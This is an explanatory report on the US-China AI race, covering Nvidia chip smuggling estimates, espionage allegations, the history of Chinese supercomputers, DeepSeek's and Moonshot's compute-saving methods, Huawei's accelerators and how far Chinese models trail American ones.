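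The $160 million includes failed attempts. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts only 1,776 chips that apparently reached China, which would cost about $53 million at $30,000 each. Prosecutors mention a logistics company in Hong Kong and an AI company in China, but no state body.

Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. If the central figure is right, doing the same work without the smuggled chips would have required China to raise the utilisation of its remaining chips by half, say from 30% to 45%, and few stolen documents could provide a gain that large.

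Epoch reached its figure in two ways. It listed alleged diversions outside China, discounted the doubtful ones and scaled up the total to account for undetected ones, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000. The first method depends heavily on how much smuggling investigators detect. The true total is four times the detected amount if they find a quarter of it, but only 1.25 times if they find 80%.

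Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the diversions on Epoch's list. In one, employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia and used dummy machines to fool inspectors. According to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*, prosecutors trace only about $510 million of that to China, during a few weeks in 2025. They also allege, however, that most of the servers the company ordered for the defendants ended up there. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that denies smuggling. Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips had reached China.

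Trade statistics give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Other estimates vary widely. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China, which could mean 1.5 million chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*. If most were Blackwells, each equivalent to more than two H100s, the total would be about twice Epoch's upper limit. SemiAnalysis's estimate covers a longer period, and the firm has not published the number of chips behind it.

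Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and says that diversion in recent court cases came to less than 0.5% of its products. Nvidia and its critics could both be nearly right. Epoch's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up only about 3% of the world's AI compute, but they are a large share of China's total because China has so much less compute than the United States.

Selling these chips is legal in China, and governments seldom enforce each other's export controls. Mint's *Who is Alice Huang?* reported that Singapore's police take the same position on "unilateral" controls. The Chinese government discourages its companies from buying American chips, to help Huawei, but Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* says that officials often ignore the black market.

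There are small signs that the Chinese government does more than tolerate purchases of restricted chips. The American research group C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. An Israeli security firm detected 32 banned B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The firm could not tell where the chips were, so they may belong to one of China Telecom's customers.

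Larger smuggling operations may have supplied leading AI companies. The Cipher Brief recounts a report in The Information that DeepSeek was training a model on thousands of smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Smugglers allegedly set up data centres in Southeast Asia, waited until they had been inspected, then dismantled them and took the servers into China. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate this.

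### The chips TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei had its own accelerator design but lacked a factory that could make the chip well in large numbers. American rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in September 2020. In late 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator and found silicon that TSMC had made. The silicon matched a design that Sophgo, a Chinese chip company, had ordered.

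TSMC made nearly three million of these chips, and they probably ended up with Huawei, according to unnamed sources in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). A factory where only 40% of chips work would have to make about 7.5 million to get three million working ones. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights later found TSMC silicon in the newer Ascend 910C too. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up* estimated that the supply was enough for about a million accelerators, each using two of the chips.

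Sophgo denies any involvement, and TSMC says it has delivered nothing to Huawei since September 2020, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after the discovery. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation, and by April 2025 TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion or more.

CXMT took nearly seven years to get from the notes on Samsung's recipe to mass production of 18-nanometre memory, but it could keep using what it had learned. Huawei received finished chips from TSMC and lost that supply when TSMC stopped shipping. The Chinese government benefited from the orders because Huawei is central to its plans for AI hardware, though there is no public evidence that it arranged them.

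### The allegations about Nvidia's chief executive

In October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang, a senior executive at Megaspeed, was passing information to Beijing. The agencies were alarmed because she was close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who is not related to her. He resigned on 12 November. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump pressed for his return.

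According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he told a Senate committee on 3 December that he had had an affair with her and had not reported it to the board or the government. He said he had never given her sensitive information about Nvidia and did not believe she was a spy.

She has not responded to requests for comment, and Reuters could not confirm that she had links to Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the allegation "unsubstantiated" and a smear, according to Outlook India's *China Rejects Jensen Huang 'Chinese Spy' Allegations, Calls Claims A Smear*. Singapore's home ministry rejected a Wall Street Journal report that it had investigated her alleged intelligence ties, though its investigation of Megaspeed continues. Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence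 service, told Mint that nobody had offered "solid evidence either way".

A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman (2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*) that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia. Attorney General Todd Blanche repeated this on 6 December (ABC News, 2026, *Blanche*). But the department had not formally investigated Huang before his reinstatement and relied on continuing investigations of two Nvidia customers, Supermicro and Megaspeed, so its conclusion may change (The Korea Times, 2026, *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement*). Blanche has also said that anyone at Nvidia found to have committed a crime will be charged (Ma, 2026, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*).

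Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. It rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the chips when it checked in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, and Jensen Huang said it had "counted every one".

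His testimony in December is hard to reconcile with that. He told senators that Megaspeed had seemed not to want Nvidia to look in all the boxes, and that Nvidia's top lawyer had then stopped sales to Megaspeed. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating.

If American officials are right about Alice Huang, the ministry ordered the spying, but Megaspeed's purchases could still have been ordinary business. Nobody has publicly alleged that she obtained a chip design or a manufacturing secret, and Nvidia says that regional cloud customers do not receive its sensitive trade secrets. Inkster thought Nvidia's chief executive would have been a target because he could influence Trump's policy on chip exports. Advance knowledge of that policy, or a reliable supply of chips, could have been more useful to China than Nvidia documents that no Chinese factory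 could use.

### American espionage against China

The clearest evidence of American spying on a Chinese technology company is more than a decade old. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described Shotgiant, an operation in which the NSA broke into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. The agency copied internal emails, a customer list and the source code of some products. It wanted to find out whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military, and to learn how to spy on other countries through the equipment Huawei sold them.

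In the terms used for Chinese cases, the NSA's taking of source code was government-ordered theft of a valuable trade secret. There is no public evidence that the NSA passed the code to Cisco or any other American competitor.

China has since made many accusations. In 2022 its national computer-virus centre accused the NSA of taking more than 140 gigabytes of data from Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. In December 2024 its cyber emergency centre accused American intelligence of breaking into a large technology company and an advanced-materials design institute to steal trade secrets. The second accusation, if true, is more awkward for Washington because it concerns commercial secrets. But the cyber emergency centre did not name either victim, so outsiders can check little of what it said. Both centres' conclusions serve the Chinese government's interests,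 as American indictments of Chinese hackers serve Washington's.

No government is publicly known to have stolen AI know-how from a Chinese supercomputing centre. CNN reported in April 2026 that an anonymous hacker was offering what was supposedly more than ten petabytes of data from the national centre in Tianjin, including defence research. Specialists who looked at samples thought they were probably genuine, but the centre did not confirm the theft and nobody linked the hacker to a state. Such data would mostly reveal what the centre's users were calculating, not how to build its supercomputer.

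American agencies also have less reason to steal from China's AI companies, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and others publish their model weights and many of their methods. The secrets most useful to Washington are probably about hardware, such as SMIC's yields or where Huawei gets its memory chips, because officials could use them to tighten export controls. An operation to get such facts could stay secret for decades, so the lack of known recent examples is weak evidence that none exist.

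### How China protects its own secrets

China increasingly treats its AI researchers as holders of national secrets. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain an executive to gain leverage over China. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, a start-up that Meta was buying, from leaving the country while officials reviewed the sale.

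A broader Chinese espionage law, in effect since July 2023, covers documents, data and other material related to national security even if they are not formally state secrets. Chen urged senior officials to study the law and enforce it more strictly, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's anti-espionage chief urges stronger crackdown using legal tools*.

These measures make it harder for foreign companies to recruit Chinese engineers and for foreign spies to meet them. They could also slow China's own learning, because researchers who stay at home lose the personal contact that spreads tacit knowledge. The travel limits suggest that China now thinks it has AI knowledge worth protecting, though officials may worry just as much about losing the people who have it.

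### What each government says it does

The United States acknowledges that it spies on foreign companies but says it does not do so to help its own. A 2014 presidential directive allows agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect national security, and not to give American companies a competitive advantage. President Biden's 2022 order on signals intelligence kept this rule. In September 2015, Presidents Xi and Obama promised that their governments would not conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to benefit companies. American prosecutors have since charged hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security with such thefts, which China denies.

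There is good reason to doubt that the American line is always clear. Snowden's documents also showed the NSA spying on the Brazilian oil company Petrobras and on a European commissioner who oversaw competition cases. In 2014 The Intercept published a 2009 American intelligence study of possible futures. In one, the United States had lost its technological lead, and its spies broke into foreign research centres and then judged whether the results would help American industry. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence said the study did not reflect current policy. Still, the study suggests that planners thought the United States might abandon the rule if it fell behind.

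Jack Goldsmith, an American law professor, argued in 2013 that Washington's complaints about economic spying were weak because international law does not forbid it. Washington's distinction between spying for national security and spying to help companies also suits a country whose companies already lead. The Chinese government regards catching up in chips as a matter of national security, so it could describe stealing a chipmaking recipe for SMIC in the same terms Washington uses for breaking into Huawei.

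Still, the distinction has practical consequences. An American agency that gave Huawei's source code to Cisco would have to explain to Cisco's competitors why it had chosen Cisco, and would risk lawsuits and leaks. Chinese agencies face fewer such obstacles because China has state-owned chipmakers and a party body that assigns tasks to companies. The contrast has narrowed since August 2025, when the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel. An American intelligence agency that helped Intel would now also be helping a company its government has invested in.

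## What China has developed by its own research

China was building computers for its nuclear weapons programme decades before its companies trained language models. In both fields, Chinese teams have usually had to work with slower components than the Americans had, and much of their research has gone into getting more performance from these slower components. They have also borrowed heavily, mostly from material that anyone could read or buy.

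### From Yinhe-1 to Sunway TaihuLight

China's first computers were copies made with Soviet help. *The Development and Innovation of the First Supercomputer YH-1 in China* (Si and Feng, 2021) describes how Soviet experts trained Chinese engineers in the 1950s and let them duplicate two machines, which later helped China design its first nuclear weapons. By the 1970s the weapons designers wanted to simulate a neutron bomb, which required a computer that could do about 100 million calculations a second.

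A military institute in Changsha, now the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), took on the job. In early 1978 its chief designer, Ci Yungui, threw out eight months of work after seeing brochures for the Cray-1, the fastest American computer of the time. His staff then found the Cray-1's hardware manual at a research institute in Beijing. Cray supplied the manual to its customers, so its 200-odd pages explained what each part did but not how to make it.

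The Chinese machine, Yinhe-1, passed its official tests in December 1983, more than seven years after the first Cray-1. It ran at 20 million cycles a second, compared with the Cray-1's 80 million, because Ci's team could not get circuits as fast as Cray's. The team doubled the arithmetic units so that Yinhe-1 could produce two results per cycle. It reached 40 million results a second, half the Cray-1's 80 million. The official figure of 100 million is for instructions, and each result takes several. Ci also gave up on making every part in China, and the government bought chips and small computers abroad.

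Yinhe-1's designers started from a manual and wanted their machine to run the original's software, as the Soviet bloc's engineers did when they copied the IBM System/360. Si and Feng's account contains nothing that suggests theft, but it relies partly on NUDT's own archives, which outsiders cannot consult.

Chinese writers often say that foreign refusals to sell China computers pushed it to build its own. According to JW Insights, a Chinese trade publication, Western export controls blocked China from buying a $7 million computer through France after France recognised China in 1964, and Chinese scientists responded by developing a transistor computer, the 441B, in less than three years. But Si and Feng date the 441B to July 1964, only six months after the recognition, so its designers must have started before the refusal.

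For most of the 2000s and early 2010s, China could simply buy processors. Tianhe-1A, an NUDT machine with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, took first place in November 2010 on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations. By November 2015 China had 109 machines on the list, and 108 of them used American processors, according to the market researcher IDC. Chinese organisations had supplied nearly nine-tenths of the 109, so they had plenty of practice assembling and connecting large systems.

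NUDT's next machine, Tianhe-2, took first place in 2013 using Intel chips throughout. TOP500 reported a plan to add more Intel chips in 2015, doubling its peak speed to 110 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second). The US government blocked the upgrade. Intel told The Register (2015) that the Commerce Department had refused it an export licence. According to eWeek, the department blacklisted NUDT and three supercomputing centres in February 2015 over suspected nuclear weapons work.

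*Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (Feldman, 2017) describes NUDT's "plan B" of replacing Intel's accelerators with its own Matrix-2000, a chip more than twice as fast. The machine kept its Intel host processors. The upgrade was finished about two years later than originally planned, and the machine was 14% slower than the original plan called for. WikiChip indicates that NUDT was already planning the Matrix-2000 before the ban, so the ban probably made the chip more urgent but did not prompt its development.

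In June 2016, Sunway TaihuLight took first place in the supercomputer rankings at 93 petaflops, the first Chinese machine to do so with only Chinese processors. Its 260-core chip came from a line of processors that another state institute had already used in a machine in 2011. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, thinks the American embargo probably did not affect TaihuLight's timetable, though it did lead to a more concerted effort on domestic chips.

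Some observers suspected that the TaihuLight chip derived from the Alpha, an American processor of the 1990s. Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who co-founded the TOP500, said it did not, but he was relying on answers from the Chinese centre, according to The Next Platform's *A Look Inside China's Chart-Topping New Supercomputer*. TaihuLight had little memory, and on a test that depends on moving data quickly it reached only 0.3% of its peak speed. Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) gives a figure of 2.8% for Fugaku, a later Japanese machine.

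### The unlisted machines and LineShine

In June 2019 the Commerce Department blacklisted Sugon, a leading supercomputer maker, and three affiliates, as Winston & Strawn reported. One affiliate, Higon, had been making processors from designs licensed from the American company AMD. In April 2021 the US Department of Commerce (2021) added seven more supercomputing organisations, including the national centre in Shenzhen. Chinese centres then stopped submitting results to the TOP500, and this secrecy, much more than a decline in Chinese supercomputing, reduced China's presence on the list. The number of Chinese machines listed fell from 228 in November 2019 to 18 in November 2026, against 163 American ones, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026).

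Elektroniktidningen's *Så bluffar USA om sina superdatorer* (2025), a polemical Swedish article, says that two unlisted Chinese machines had each reached 1.3 exaflops (1,300 petaflops) by 2021. One of them, the successor to TaihuLight, has 102,400 processors with a peak of 13.8 teraflops each, according to *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025). Its total peak is therefore 1.4 exaflops, and a result of 1.3 would be 92% of that. None of the fastest listed machines reaches much more than 80%, so the claimed figure is probably too high for the standard test. At 75% of peak, the machine would still have passed one exaflop about a year before Frontier, the first American machine to do so.

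China returned to the list in June 2026 with LineShine, which the Shenzhen centre built with partners. It reached 2.198 exaflops, a fifth more than El Capitan, the fastest American machine on the list. Each of its roughly 45,000 LX2 processors has 304 cores with built-in units for the matrix multiplications that AI needs, and the machine has no separate accelerators. Dongarra says that hardware development began in 2023, shortly after the first broad American chip controls, so the controls are more likely to have helped produce LineShine than TaihuLight.

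Nobody has officially said who designed or manufactured the LX2. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) lists KML among LineShine's software, and KML is the name of the mathematics library for Huawei's Kunpeng processors. This suggests that Huawei took part but doesn't prove it.

LineShine is much less impressive as an AI machine. The TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. On a test that allows lower precision, LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Dongarra estimates LineShine's peak at about 11 exaflops with 16-bit numbers. The 6,144 Nvidia GPUs on which Reflection AI trained its Beam model had a combined peak of about 14 exaflops. They fill 85 racks that would draw roughly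 10 megawatts, compared with LineShine's 42.

The large cloud companies seldom submit their AI machines to the list. If they did, LineShine would not be in the top five, according to Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, quoted in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). Most of China's AI computing also takes place on machines other than LineShine. An official put the country's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,592 exaflops in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026), and LineShine's 11 exaflops would be less than half a per cent of that. The official figure does not show how much of the capacity comes from Nvidia's chips.

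### How DeepSeek and Moonshot save compute

DeepSeek's best-known contributions are methods for training and running a model with less hardware. It developed V3, the model R1 is built on, using Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia had designed for China. DeepSeek published these methods in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the R1 paper of January 2025.

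The largest saving comes from a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of small networks called experts. A router chooses a few of them for each token and adds up their outputs. V3 has 256 experts in a layer and uses eight at a time, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active for each token.

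DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active weight per token, the calculation is:

- with 37 billion active weights: 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations
- with all 671 billion active: 6 × 671 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 operations

Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 57 days on the company's 2,048 GPUs, at a rental cost of about $5.5 million, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). A dense model of the same size would have needed about 18 times as much computation, which would have occupied the same machines for nearly three years and cost about $100 million. This comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's savings, because a dense model with 671 billion weights would probably be more capable than V3. The $5.5 million also excludes salaries and all earlier experiments.

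Google researchers described large mixture-of-experts language models in 2017, but these models are difficult to train. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips holding those experts fall behind and the others wait. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, as *LIMINAL* (2025) explains, but the penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the router's scores directly, lowering an expert's score when it was overloaded and raising it when it was underused. To cope with limited bandwidth between chips, DeepSeek also restricted each token to experts on at most four machines and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU for communication.

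A second method reduces the memory a model needs while it writes. For every earlier token in a conversation, a language model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that it does not have to recalculate them. In a long conversation this store can fill a GPU's memory. DeepSeek's "multi-head latent attention" stores one compressed list of numbers per token and expands it when needed. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) says that earlier ways of shrinking the store made models less accurate, and that this one performs better. It can shrink the store by up to 93.3%, so a chip with room for ten long conversations could hold about 150.

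DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Nvidia's chips multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, and the numbers take up half the memory. But an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so if a large group of numbers shares one scale and one of them is enormous, the small ones all round to nearly the same value. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so that an enormous number affects only the precision of its own block, and added up the results at higher precision. In its tests on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

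The fourth method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), made R1's reinforcement learning cheaper. In the usual approach, a second model, often as large as the first, estimates how well the first should do on each problem, so that the training can reward answers that beat the estimate. GRPO does without the second model. The student model attempts the same problem several times, and the software compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

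advantage of an attempt = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each answer is rated by how many standard deviations its score is from the average, so a right answer gets +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt in 16 is right, it gets +3.87, so the model learns most from rare successes. Training with this method alone raised an experimental version of R1 from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME mathematics competition. DeepSeek later said that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of the cost of training V3.

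Moonshot's best-known method originated in the United States. In late 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan and several colleagues published Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's weights after each training step. Moonshot reported in February 2025 that, with some changes, Muon needed about half the compute of the standard rule. Moonshot then added a step that stops certain values in the attention mechanism from growing too large, and used the modified method to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights.

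Both companies' models have grown since. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). K3 was about a month and a half behind the best American models on a popular index that emphasizes agents and short coding tasks, and about five months behind on Epoch AI's broader index. It matched the best American model at writing fast code for GPUs, but did worse in advanced mathematics than an American model seven months older. It may also have needed more weights than some American models it roughly matched, though American companies do not publish their models' sizes.

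Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. In early December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that it was about three months behind the best public American models.

### Huawei's answer to slower chips

With the CloudMatrix 384, Huawei applies the same reasoning to hardware as Ci Yungui did in 1978. Its accelerator, the Ascend 910C, is less than a third as fast as Nvidia's GPU of the same period, so Huawei links more than five times as many accelerators as there are GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared the two systems in April 2025.

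| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Peak speed at 16-bit precision | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| High-bandwidth memory | 49 terabytes | 14 terabytes |
| Power | 559 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts |

Nvidia connects the 72 GPUs in its system with copper cables, which are cheap and reliable but work at these speeds only over a couple of metres. Huawei's system fills 16 racks, so its signals have to travel further and are sent as light through optical fibre. This takes nearly 7,000 optical transceivers, each of which uses power and can fail.

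Huawei's CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's machine, but in China this is a modest disadvantage. Running it at full power for a year takes about 4.9 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost around $340,000 at an assumed seven cents each, while the Financial Times reported a price of about $8 million for the machine itself. Chips are the scarce component, and each CloudMatrix needs 384 of them.

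*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that Huawei's system ran DeepSeek-R1 at 1,943 tokens a second per accelerator when writing answers, slightly above the average of 1,850 that DeepSeek achieved on its H800s. Huawei's figure comes from a test and DeepSeek's from a working service, so the two are probably closer to equal than the figures imply. The H800 was also an old chip by then.

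Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 950, is now in use. TechNode reported that DeepSeek said in December 2026 that 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. When Huawei announced the chip in September 2025, it promised one petaflop at 8-bit precision, less than a quarter of the speed of Nvidia's B200, which was already on sale. Huawei again planned to make up for the slower chip by using more of them, with 8,192 in one system.

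Huawei also said that the 950 would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design, without naming the manufacturer. The first version was to move 1.6 terabytes of data a second, a third of the H200's rate. CXMT, the obvious domestic supplier, was still struggling to produce such memory reliably in mid-2026. Yet China can get fairly large quantities of it, since LineShine's processors carry about 1.5 million gigabytes, as much as 10,000 H200s. Each stack holds only 4 gigabytes, against 16 on Nvidia's H100. A smaller stack needs fewer layers and should be easier to make, so a manufacturer with CXMT's problems might be able to produce it, but the memory could also have come from imported stock.

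### Where the researchers trained and where they live

Most of the people behind DeepSeek's methods trained in China. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, traced the careers of 201 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half (111) had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter (49) had spent time at an American institution. Engineers who have never worked in the United States cannot have taken files from a job at an American company there, but they could still have used American models' answers, and they certainly read American papers.

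Other data on the field as a whole support this. The think tank MacroPolo tracked researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers worldwide. The share of this group working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. But few established researchers have returned to China. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment looked up 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American universities or companies. China's gain therefore seems to come mainly from young researchers who start their careers there.

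American investigations have pushed some scientists to leave. An early example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California who lost his security clearance in 1950 during an anti-communist inquiry, left for China five years later and led its missile programme. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding, though several of those cases collapsed.

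*Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose sharply after the campaign against theft began. In its survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent, 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States and 61% had thought about leaving. The respondents were volunteers, who may have been more worried than average. The pandemic and better-funded Chinese laboratories also encouraged people to move, and because the study covers all sciences, it does not show how many AI researchers left. Still, fear of investigation is the most direct explanation for these answers, and if the campaign drives researchers out, China gains skills it could not have obtained through theft.

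### American companies that build on Chinese work

Because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish their models' weights, American companies can start from a Chinese model instead of training their own. According to The Record, two US House committees reported in November 2026 that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool, were among the companies using Chinese models. The committee chairs considered this a security risk but acknowledged that the models were cheap, easy to adapt and good. In October 2025, Thinking Machines, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, launched Tinker, a service for customising models, including Alibaba's Qwen models.

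American researchers have also adopted Chinese methods. The Allen Institute for AI based the reinforcement learning for its Olmo 3 model on GRPO. Adopting these methods probably matters more in the long run than using any particular model.

### What still depends on foreign tools and data

LineShine's builders describe it as fully domestic, and Tom's Hardware points out that it has no Western parts for Washington to cut off. This is broadly true of the finished hardware, but the processor uses an instruction set from the British company Arm, and the AI software includes PyTorch, which Meta developed. China can keep using both because PyTorch is open source and the chip already exists.

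Chip production depends more on foreign suppliers. Chinese factories still make their best chips on ASML's older machines, and many Chinese chip designers rely on software from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence. The US government banned sales of that software for several weeks in 2025, then lifted the ban as part of a trade deal. TechInsights found TSMC-made silicon in the Ascend 910C, so even the CloudMatrix, which uses that chip, is only partly a Chinese achievement.

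DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's chips, and its methods for low-precision arithmetic and communication fit those chips closely. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's accelerators, met persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia for training. It kept Huawei's chips for running the model, which is much easier than training because a fault interrupts a few answers rather than a calculation shared by thousands of chips.

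Chinese companies also need foreign data. Interconnected reports that one Chinese researcher said he loved Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages collected by an American non-profit. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add them deliberately. Any model trained on recent web pages will absorb some of these answers, and export controls can do very little to prevent it.

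## How much theft has changed the balance

Chinese AI companies have a small fraction of American companies' compute, but their best models are only a few months behind. Theft could explain part of this, and so could Chinese research, published papers and lawful purchases. Theft's contribution depends on the size of the gaps and on how much time a stolen secret can save.

### Compute and models at the end of 2026

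Since 2022, 72% of new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI, which used customs records and included Chinese-made chips. The ratio is similar for spending. Goldman Sachs expected the largest American cloud companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026 and their main Chinese counterparts about $102 billion, according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026). A United Nations report cited by Mint puts China's share higher, at 15% of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers, against 75% for the United States. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) published the same shares in April 2025, so the UN figures may be old.

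In the autumn of 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated China's total AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100s, including about a million that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres (ServerNews, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). The institute expected the total to nearly double to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with about 65% of it on American-designed chips. It made that forecast before Washington restricted such rentals in November.

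The gap between the two countries' largest sites is wider than the gap between their national totals. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the biggest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated from satellite images that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. Epoch AI found that the world's largest site had reached that size two years earlier, and that the capacity of the largest site has since doubled every seven months.

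The best Chinese models are much closer to the American ones. By Sebastian Raschka's calculation, the leading open-weight model on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains that he got this figure by taking an open model's score on a fixed version of a general index and finding when a closed model that the public could use first scored as high.

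### Why the estimates of the lag differ

Raschka's figure depends on the day he calculates it. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. A month later the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, so comparisons made just after a Chinese launch make China's lag look smaller than it usually is.

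The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. On a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, open models trailed by about seven months. Epoch estimated in May that the lag on its general index had averaged four months since January. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, about four months behind on narrow cybersecurity tasks and seven on long ones. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

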